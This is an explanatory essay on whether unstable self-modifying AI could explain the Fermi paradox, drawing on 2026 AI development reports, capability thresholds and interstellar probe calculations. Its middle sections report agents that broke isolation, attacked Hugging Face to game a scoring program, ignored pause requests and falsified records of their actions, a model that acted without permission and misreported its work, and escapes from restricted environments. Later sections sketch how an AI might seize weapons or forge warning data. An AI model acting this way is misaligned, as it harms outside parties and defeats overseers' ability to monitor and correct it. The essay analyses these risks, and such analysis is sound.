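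A self-modifying AI could also protect itself through repetition. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so an average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. An agent can judge a proposed rewrite of its code several times before adopting it, but it cannot average actions it cannot undo, such as releasing a pathogen. Erratic errors are therefore less of a threat to its own code than to the world around it.

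### Lost refusals and changed goals

Many of the safety scores above measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that starts writing malware on request has undergone a form of value drift, since its earlier version would not have endorsed doing so. But the harmful aim is still the user's, and the change does not show that the model has acquired an aim of its own that it would pursue without being asked. The unstable AI in Raiden's argument acts on its own goals rather than on a request.

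Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is a shallow, late addition that later changes easily wear away. Two simple remedies they tried worked partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. For one Absolute-Zero model, a short course of safety training recovered about 70% of the lost safety score. Omohundro argued that an agent that had adopted new goals and understood what was happening would have reason to resist correction, but these experiments showed no sign of resistance.

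Zhao and colleagues also tried adding memories of refusals. Their agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests. This looks like a change in how readily the agents act, which can increase or decrease while their goals stay the same.

The assistants in *SEABench* come closer to acting on altered values, because they broke safety rules during ordinary tasks without being asked. But they were still trying to complete the user's task and had learned to take less care over it. Stronger evidence would come from an autonomous agent that developed a new aim over many rounds of self-modification, pursued it across unrelated tasks and protected it from correction. Gong and colleagues similarly say that earlier research on misalignment does not by itself establish drift from one update to the next. Researchers would have to trace whether an altered priority persists in the agent and influences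 its later modifications.

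## What AI development in 2026 shows

AI companies now use their models for much of the research that produces the next ones. This is the closest real case to the self-modifying AI that Raiden imagined. The main difference is that people still decide which changes to keep.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published figures on Claude's role in the company's AI research and development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the main result, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February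 and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

Anthropic measured this itself, drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to misjudge its own contribution, the figure is wrong by an unknown amount, though that alone would not easily explain such a steep rise.

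METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In November, it estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. Staff with access to the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated the gain or most of the extra output did not lead to better models.

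ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

Progress sped up as Claude took on more of the work. This is evidence against a net loss of competence from one generation to the next, at least while people filter the results, but benchmark scores reveal little about a model's values. Anthropic is less confident about values. The Decoder reports the company's warning that, if AI could build its successors without people, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

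### Developers as a selection process

A company that trains a bad model can drop it and go back to an earlier one, so a crash ends only that version. To end the whole line of models, a fault would have to get into every version worth returning to, or stop the company from training any more.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but less reliable at reporting what it had done. It sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

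GPT-6.1 Astra had not crashed. It had become more capable but less restrained, as agents did in many of the self-modification experiments. A company that selected models only by how much work they finished would probably have kept it. OpenAI also tested how the model behaved while working, which most of those experiments did not do, and rejected it for that behavior.

*OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), InfoCity's Russian-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI expected to use the rejected version's base for more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for new GPT-6 models. Going back to the base would remove the fault if it arose in the last stage of training, but later models could inherit it if it was already in the base. OpenAI said it would look for the cause.

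OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not mention whether the new model came from the 6.1 base. Either way, the failure of one version delayed the model line by a matter of weeks.

This kind of selection removes only the faults that developers detect, and a model that misreports its own actions makes them harder to detect. Developers also can't read everything their agents do, and at Anthropic automatic systems do nearly all of the screening. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

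A decision about release can also come too late to keep a model from influencing its successors. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased internal models. If such a model had a subtle fault, it could have affected the design of the next model before anyone tested the first for public release.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers can discard a misbehaving model only after they notice the problem, and by then the model may have done harm. According to the early-crash claim, a faulty AI would usually break down before it did harm. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and two detailed accounts describe how the intrusion ended.

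Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

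Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to deceive the scoring program, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials.

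Several events interrupted them:

| Date in July | What happened | Cause | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | An internal OpenAI service that they used to communicate failed | Their own heavy use of it | Set up a new message board on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service and erased the old messages |
| 12 July | Most agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators | Probably an unexpected external process | The remaining agents continued |
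| 13 July | The remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out | Some went on attacking OpenAI's own network |
| 19 July | OpenAI began to stop the test runs | A security alert | The runs ended |

The outage of 4 July comes closest to a self-inflicted crash, because the agents overloaded a service they depended on. OpenAI repaired the service for its own purposes, not yet understanding the significance of the messages it had erased, and new agents were using it to communicate again within days.

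Hugging Face acted before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Some individual agents crashed or ended their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Losing these agents did not weaken the group, which kept what they had learned.

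A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and left, and says others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents refused because they still applied an ethical limit and were competent enough to recognise that the group had crossed it. No fault had disabled them, so their refusal does not support the early-crash claim. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in during the main phase of the attack.

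### Whether harm needs stable goals

The agents left notes for one another and adopted one another's aims, but they did not retrain their model or design a successor. The incident is therefore no evidence about whether self-modification causes crashes. It is relevant to another part of Raiden's argument, that an AI without stable goals could still do serious damage.

The agents' aims changed easily. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm". One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The group was also disorganised. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and some attempts to coordinate ended in conflict.

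The agents could still do damage partly because they shared one aim that barely changed, which was to make the scoring program pass them. This aim gave hundreds of agents a reason to cooperate for several days. One agent, which had a much larger budget than most, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When the attack turned up nothing useful for its purpose, that agent seemed to lose interest. An AI with no lasting aim might not have managed an operation this long. The incident suggests that a few days of shared purpose can be enough to do damage, and that the purpose does not have to survive from one version of an AI to the next.

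Their persistence was also senseless by their own standard. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them. They could have submitted those answers and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. This is a real but modest example of the mix of power and faulty reasoning that Raiden described.

### Where the fault came from and how fast developers stopped it

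OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, attempts at elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common. Training then reinforced the cheating because the reward measured success better than it measured conduct. The model's behaviour grew worse over many updates, but it remained skilled enough to find previously unknown security flaws. People, not an AI, designed this training, but an AI that trained its successor with the same reward could produce the same result.

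The agents also tampered with the evidence that selection depends on. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents said they meant to fool the scoring program, not people. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts.

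OpenAI was slow to react the first time. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Nearly two months passed before the company began to stop the runs. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards it quarantined the internal model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI later said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and restarted a large run on 28 August.

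The next known failure during training came on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted work with its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used other AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

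Each time, OpenAI was able to continue developing its line of models. People outside the company had less protection. By late October, according to ANI, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Discarding a faulty version doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, so the danger from a faulty AI depends on what it can do in the hours or weeks before somebody stops it.

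## Whether destructive technology arrives before interstellar probes

The harm an AI can do before it crashes or somebody stops it depends on the technology within its reach. Raiden gave little reason for the premise that weapons come first, beyond remarking that a successful probe would be very advanced. Human history fits the premise so far, since the United States built nuclear weapons in 1945 and nobody has yet built a self-replicating probe. But an AI would not have to repeat that history, because it would start with the technology people have already made.

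### Inventing, building and seizing

An AI could invent a new destructive technology, such as hostile nanotechnology, or build one that people already know how to make, such as a pathogen. It could also seize an existing weapon by breaking into the computers that control it or deceiving the people who do. Seizing a weapon usually takes the least ability, because others have already done the research and manufacturing.

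The best general reason to expect weapons first is that they already exist, while an AI would have to invent an interstellar probe without a tested design to copy. The existence of weapons also weakens the early-crash claim, because if an AI can seize one before modifying itself, it has little opportunity to crash while it is still harmless.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. To build its own, an AI would need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and hard to hide, so seizing existing warheads is more plausible. Armed forces keep their launch networks apart from the public internet and require people to confirm an order. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI could get past these barriers.

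In 1979, a training exercise ran by mistake on American warning computers and looked like a large Soviet missile attack until officers checked the radars and satellites. An AI that could forge data from several of these sources at once might provoke a nuclear launch without controlling any weapons. It would need access and skill at deception, but not new physics or factories.

### Cyberattack

Hacking is the destructive ability that AI developers have measured most directly. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, the company had said only that it could not rule this out. A model meets the threshold if it satisfies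 either of these conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In one test, Astra found a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a single web file. The attack escaped the sandbox, where the browser isolates untrusted code, and ran commands on the machine. In another test, Astra combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. It also found and used two unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing it on 20 known ones.

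The threshold describes how well a model can attack, but it is a poor indicator of how much damage would follow. Taking over a browser does far less damage than keeping a country's electricity off for months. For an unstable AI, hacking may matter most as a way to seize other resources, such as computers to run on, money, laboratory equipment and perhaps weapons.

OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber functions, but the model still has those abilities. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse them unprompted, using some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. An AI can therefore have a destructive technology for a long time without using it, at least while people train it for restraint.

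### Biological weapons

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons roughly follow the distinction between building known weapons and inventing new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams that included experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, although the new wording sounds harder to satisfy.

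In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the assumption that this model also had CB-1 capabilities. In June, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

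These judgments are hard to check. In an outside review of the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic relies on evaluations that take a lot of human labour, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but can no longer give that assurance. Anthropic's systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

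Both thresholds measure how much an AI could help people. An AI acting alone would also need a person or machine to grow and release the pathogen. It might order genetic material from a supplier, hire a laboratory under a false pretext or take over automated equipment. People might notice any of these steps, but none requires an industry that does not exist yet.

### Runaway nanotechnology

The most extreme candidate is the assembler, which Eric Drexler proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Assemblers would be machines small enough to build products, including copies of themselves, by positioning individual molecules. Drexler warned that if such machines could feed on living matter, they might outcompete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger that became known as the "gray goo" problem.

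Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how quickly it could happen. He supposed that the simplest replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the growth, the total mass of replicators after a time t would be

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ (tau) is the copying time. A single replicator weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in the biosphere could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them. The mass would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², which takes 76 copying times, or a little over two hours.

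Other limits make the process much slower:

- Distance. Replicators drifting on the wind from one site would need about a month to cover the Earth. With a million release sites, evenly spaced, they would need only 40 minutes.
- Materials. Living things contain little sulphur. Replicators built to existing designs could take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves while they collected enough.
- Heat. With foreseeable methods, building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

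Heat matters most because an attacker cannot avoid it by planning the release well. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to notice. A process that released a thousandth of the heat could finish much sooner, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for an effective defence.

That conclusion is less reassuring if only an AI has the technology. The defences Freitas had in mind use nanotechnology as sophisticated as the attacker's, so without it the AI's makers might watch the temperature rise for 20 months and be unable to respond. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expected a defence to take significant effort to develop and deploy, even for defenders who had the technology.

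Some chemists doubt that assemblers are possible. Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too thick to work in so small a space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers and that living cells already assemble complex molecules. Smalley answered that cells do their chemistry in water, which rules out many of the hard materials Drexler wanted. Bacteria prove that microscopic replicators can exist, but they can't eat everything, and the fastest take about 20 minutes to reproduce.

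Researchers can now move single atoms across a surface and fold DNA into simple moving parts. Nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself in the wild. Freitas thought a replicator able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was very unlikely to arise by accident. An unstable AI would have to stay competent throughout the effort to build one.

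### What an interstellar probe needs

A von Neumann probe has to brake at its destination and then copy itself. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the mass and energy required. It separates the replicator, which arrives and copies itself, from the rest of the probe, which is mostly braking fuel.

Their upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to reproduce. Their preferred figure is 30 grams, including the AI that controls it. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. This shows that a small object can contain enough instructions and machinery to build a large one. However, an acorn grows in soil and air that life has already enriched, whereas a replicator would have to start with asteroid rock.

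A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, would accelerate the probe, so it needs to carry fuel only to slow down. The necessary launch mass follows from the rocket equation for speeds close to that of light:

launch mass = arriving mass × e^(artanh(v/c)/u)

Here v is the cruising speed, c is the speed of light, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and u measures how effectively the engine uses its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.0397 for nuclear fission, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter. They chose three combinations that could reach other galaxies with a 30-gram replicator:

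| Braking engine | Cruising speed | Launch mass | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules |

For comparison, humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. The antimatter probe seems to need little energy only because it is light. Its fuel would include kilograms of antimatter, and physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram.

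The fission figure is too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that the engine goes on working while the whole probe, including the engine, burns down to 30 grams, but a nuclear chain reaction needs far more fuel than that to keep going. A real engine would have some minimum size. On the other hand, a probe that only has to reach a nearby star can travel much more slowly. The same equation gives these launch masses for a probe that brakes with fission:

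| Arriving mass | At 50% of light speed | At 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 31 tonnes | 0.4 kg |
| 100 kg, with a small engine | 100,000 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes |
| 500 tonnes | 510 million tonnes | 6,300 tonnes |

Slower probes also depend less on the assumptions about engine efficiency and dust, which Armstrong and Sandberg regard as the most vulnerable part of the design. If the fission engine were half as efficient, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold at 50% of light speed, but less than threefold at 10%. They assume that a probe can survive a collision as violent as a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram would exceed that limit, but at 10% the grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier.

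A probe travelling at 10% of light speed would reach the nearest star in about 42 years. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have already worked for longer than that. Launching the 1.3-tonne probe would take about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, if half of that energy reached it. The main obstacles to sending a single probe to a nearby star are therefore the launcher and the replicator, rather than endurance or energy. Nobody has accelerated anything so large to a comparable speed. The replicator is probably the greater obstacle, because no machine can yet turn raw rock into a copy of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that people would plausibly build self-replicating machines within the next few millennia.

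### How the gap could close

A launcher that can send a probe to another star is also a weapon. At 10% of light speed, the 1.3-tonne probe would carry as much energy as 135 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. An AI could hardly gain the technology to expand before it gained the technology to destroy. The doubtful part of Raiden's premise is how much time would pass between the two.

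Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization could settle its own solar system before it masters the riskiest technologies, and that the time from gaining dangerous technologies to finishing the probe launches could be as little as "a few decades". They base this partly on a plan to take Mercury apart for solar collectors in 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the growing power supply to mine ever faster.

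Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for mining Mercury is doubtful. Most of the mining happens in the last four years, and even if only a tenth of the energy turned into heat on the planet, its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate that heat away. But they need Mercury to reach every accessible galaxy, and an AI could launch one probe to a nearby star without it. Years spent only on building also add no risk from self-modification.

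Molecular manufacturing could do the most to shorten the interval between weapons and interstellar probes. A general-purpose assembler could build weapons, but it would also supply the small, self-copying factory that a probe needs. In the worked model, there were far fewer late crashes when fewer modifications separated weapons from probes.

It is hard to predict whether an assembler would first make destructive technology or interstellar probes. A replicator on Earth could get carbon and energy more easily, because living matter supplies both and ordinary rock has very little of either. But it would also have to process thousands of different substances, while a replicator on an asteroid could specialise in a few minerals and run on sunlight. The first hostile uses might be simpler than a replicator. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from 2000, predicted that the first military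 products of nanotechnology would be better jet fighters, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, long before anything could consume the biosphere.

An AI might not need fast probes to spread. In reply to Raiden, Turchin suggested that an AI could make tiny machines able to copy themselves in space but not to travel deliberately between stars. They might fill the Galaxy in about a billion years by drifting from comet to comet. The AI would then need only self-replicating machines and a way to get them off the planet.

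Even a proper probe could probably outrun the destruction Raiden thought might catch it. At 10% of light speed, a probe passes the orbit of Neptune in less than two days. To stop it, the destruction would have to come almost immediately after launch or wreck the launcher beforehand.

An AI's dependence on industry could also shorten the time between its use of destructive weapons and its first interstellar probes. Today's AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and it would lose much of that supply if it started a nuclear war now. A competent AI would have reason to wait until machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories without people. By then it would have most of what a large replicator needs, so it might use its weapons only when its first probes were nearly ready. The long interval in Raiden's account therefore requires an AI that is skilled enough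 to get a weapon but too reckless or confused to wait.

### Damage, collapse and extinction

A weapon can do terrible damage without ending a civilization, because societies can recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. Collapse means that a society loses its industry and government for generations, though survivors may rebuild, while extinction means that there are no survivors.

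The late-crash claim would be a serious warning to the makers of an AI even if the crash caused only a collapse. To explain the Fermi paradox, however, the crash would have to cause extinction or permanent collapse, because even a 100,000-year recovery would be brief on the timescale of the Galaxy. Turchin objected that many of an AI's makers would probably survive both its rise and its halt, and that one such group of survivors would be enough to begin spreading through space.

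A large nuclear war could cause collapse by destroying cities and producing smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, but it would probably leave survivors in remote regions. Cyberattacks do most of their harm indirectly, by interrupting services that people can eventually restore. Known pathogens kill only some of the people they infect. A new pathogen designed to spread widely before anyone fell ill might do much worse, although it would have difficulty reaching isolated communities. Of these technologies, only runaway nanotechnology would destroy the biosphere.

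| Technology | Easiest route for an AI | Position in 2026 | Worst likely result | How firmly it precedes probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Inventing new attacks | GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold | Damage, or collapse if essential services stay down | Very firmly |
| Nuclear weapons | Seizing them or provoking their use | Arsenals exist, but an AI's ability to trigger them is unproven | Collapse | Very firmly for the weapons, less so for an AI's access |
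| Known pathogens | Building them | Anthropic treats several models as CB-1 | Damage, perhaps collapse | Firmly |
| New pathogens | Inventing them | Anthropic judges that its models fall short of CB-2 | Collapse, possibly extinction | Fairly firmly |
| Runaway nanotechnology | Inventing it | Nobody has an assembler | Extinction | Weakly |

The claim that destructive technology would arrive before interstellar probes is strongest for weapons that would probably leave survivors and weakest for the weapon most likely to leave none. New pathogens fit Raiden's argument better than Raiden's own examples, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. They require laboratories but no space industry, so an AI could have them long before it could build a probe. A pathogen would also leave the AI's computers intact but kill the people who keep the power on. An AI that released one before automating its own maintenance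 could therefore cause its own crash, even if its software never failed.

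## What the absence of visible alien expansion implies

An AI that ruined its makers and then crashed before spreading would leave little for a distant astronomer to see. The late-crash claim is therefore consistent with the absence of visible alien expansion, but it can explain that absence only if it holds for nearly every civilization that built an AI within reach of Earth. It must also be a better explanation than those that don't involve AI.

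Robin Hanson remarked that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", and *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* took up the point. His remark assumes that the AI lasts long enough to spread, which Raiden's proposal denies. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, also rule out hostile AI as the filter, but they mention in passing an AI that always kills everybody and later terminates itself.

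### How reliable the failure has to be

Suppose that N civilizations each build an AI, and that each AI has a chance q of launching probes that last. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no AI does so is

(1 − q)^N

For small q this is close to e^(−qN), so it depends on the expected number of launches, q × N. The chance of silence is at least 50% only if that number is about 0.69 or less.

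| Civilizations with an AI (N) | Largest q for an even chance of silence | Largest q for a 5% chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 7 in a million | 30 in a million |

The last row uses the number Turchin put to Raiden. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord make the same point about every theory of self-destruction. If only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the paradox would hardly change. With Turchin's number, 1,000 civilizations would be left to explain.

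In the harshest setting of the worked crash model, where the crash risk at the k-th modification is 2% × k, only about 2 AIs in 100 billion survive long enough to gain probes. That is far below 7 in a million, so Raiden's belief that 100,000 AIs might all fail is not absurd if the risk climbs this steeply and every AI keeps drifting until it crashes.

Even a tiny chance of settling undoes the result. An AI in that setting attempts about 8.5 modifications on average before it crashes. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling, about 850 out of 100,000 AIs settle, or 0.85%. Assuming that AIs that settle launch probes, the chance of settling at each modification must be below about one in 1.2 million for there to be an even chance that none of the 100,000 launches any. In this setting, 69% of the AIs crash before they gain weapons. Their makers survive and can build another,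 so more AIs get a chance to settle than there are civilizations.

### A trap that every design shares

These calculations treat each AI's outcome as independent of the others. Raiden's defence was that unstable AIs of different designs might converge on the same behaviour, and such convergence can change the answer completely.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that some fact about intelligence makes every self-improving AI crash before it can launch a probe. If there is no such trap, each AI has a 1% chance of launching. For 100,000 AIs,

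chance of silence = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99^100,000

The second term is about 10^−436, so the chance of silence is 10%, practically all of it from the trap. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a formula of the same form for a different shared failure, in which astronomers are systematically unable to recognise aliens.

Self-destruction could plausibly explain the absence of visible expansion only if it eliminated nearly all AIs, though not necessarily every one. Suppose 100,000 AIs had arisen. If 99.9% destroyed themselves and each of the others had a 1% chance of launching, the expected number of launches would be one and the chance of no launches about 37%. If 99% destroyed themselves, the expected number would be ten and the chance of no launches about 1 in 22,000.

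It is hard to think of a plausible candidate for this trap. Self-modification cannot destroy an AI that never modifies itself, and a civilization could build probes with the help of such an AI. Some species might also avoid the danger deliberately. James Miller argued in a comment on Raiden's post that a filter is more likely to be something nobody fears, such as a quirk of physics that destroys any planet where somebody builds a radio. He also asked what could stop an industrial planet whose single ruler lived for a thousand years and could forbid any research. Turchin answered that many risks might arrive together and interact, in which case banning most technologies would not help, though he leaned towards the rarity of life as the explanation.

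Turchin and Yampolskiy consider what a civilization could do if it suspected a trap that had caught every civilization before it. They compare it to a man who learns that Death will meet him tomorrow and has correctly predicted where he will flee. Earlier civilizations probably tried any sensible plan, so they suggest making some choices at random. If 100 civilizations have already failed, about seven random yes-or-no choices would be appropriate, since they give 128 possible combinations. After 100,000 failures, 17 choices would be needed. The chance of survival is tiny in either case, and random choices may ruin a civilization that would have done better with its best plan. The trap can also explain the absence of visible civilizations only if it catches nearly all of those that know about it and act randomly to escape. If random choices saved one civilization in ten, ten of the hundred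 would now be visible.

### Probes that outlive their maker

Raiden doubted that Turchin's simple, unchanging probes would work, because a probe intelligent enough to succeed would risk the same failure as its parent and might inherit its parent's unstable values. This argument conflates intelligence with self-modification. A probe can be highly capable and still run the same software forever, just as the language models stayed the same in most of the experiments on self-rewriting agents. If an AI stored a program that the probe could not alter, nothing in Raiden's account would make the probe drift. A fixed program would cope badly with surprises and might fail at many stars, but it would still spread if each probe produced more than one successful copy on average.

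An erratic AI might never want to build such a thing. A commenter under *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a LessWrong post of August 2014, suggested that developers would give their early prototypes goals limited to their own planet, to make them easier to understand and to limit the damage. Someone objected that energy from other stars is useful for almost any goal. The commenter replied that it would arrive far too late to help with a local one. This seems right for some goals, and it would keep some AIs at home, but not all of them. Another commenter pointed out that only one civilization has to find a way of colonising that preserves its goals.

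#### Errors in copying

Probes could also fail because small manufacturing errors build up over successive generations until the probes can no longer reproduce. Kowald (2015) proposed this in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* and calls it an error catastrophe. The idea comes from biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, consist partly of proteins that earlier ribosomes made. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally operate above that threshold.

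Kowald illustrates the effect with a toy model. Each probe works 95% as well as its parent, and reproduction stops when quality falls to 10% of the original. Copying takes 500 years at first and longer as quality declines. The probes travel at 1% of light speed between stars five light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They stop near 225 light years, after about 45 generations.

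That distance depends almost entirely on the assumed loss of 5% per copy. With a loss of 1%, the probes would travel about 1,150 light years. With a loss of 0.01%, they would travel about 115,000 light years, which is more than the width of the Galaxy's main disc.

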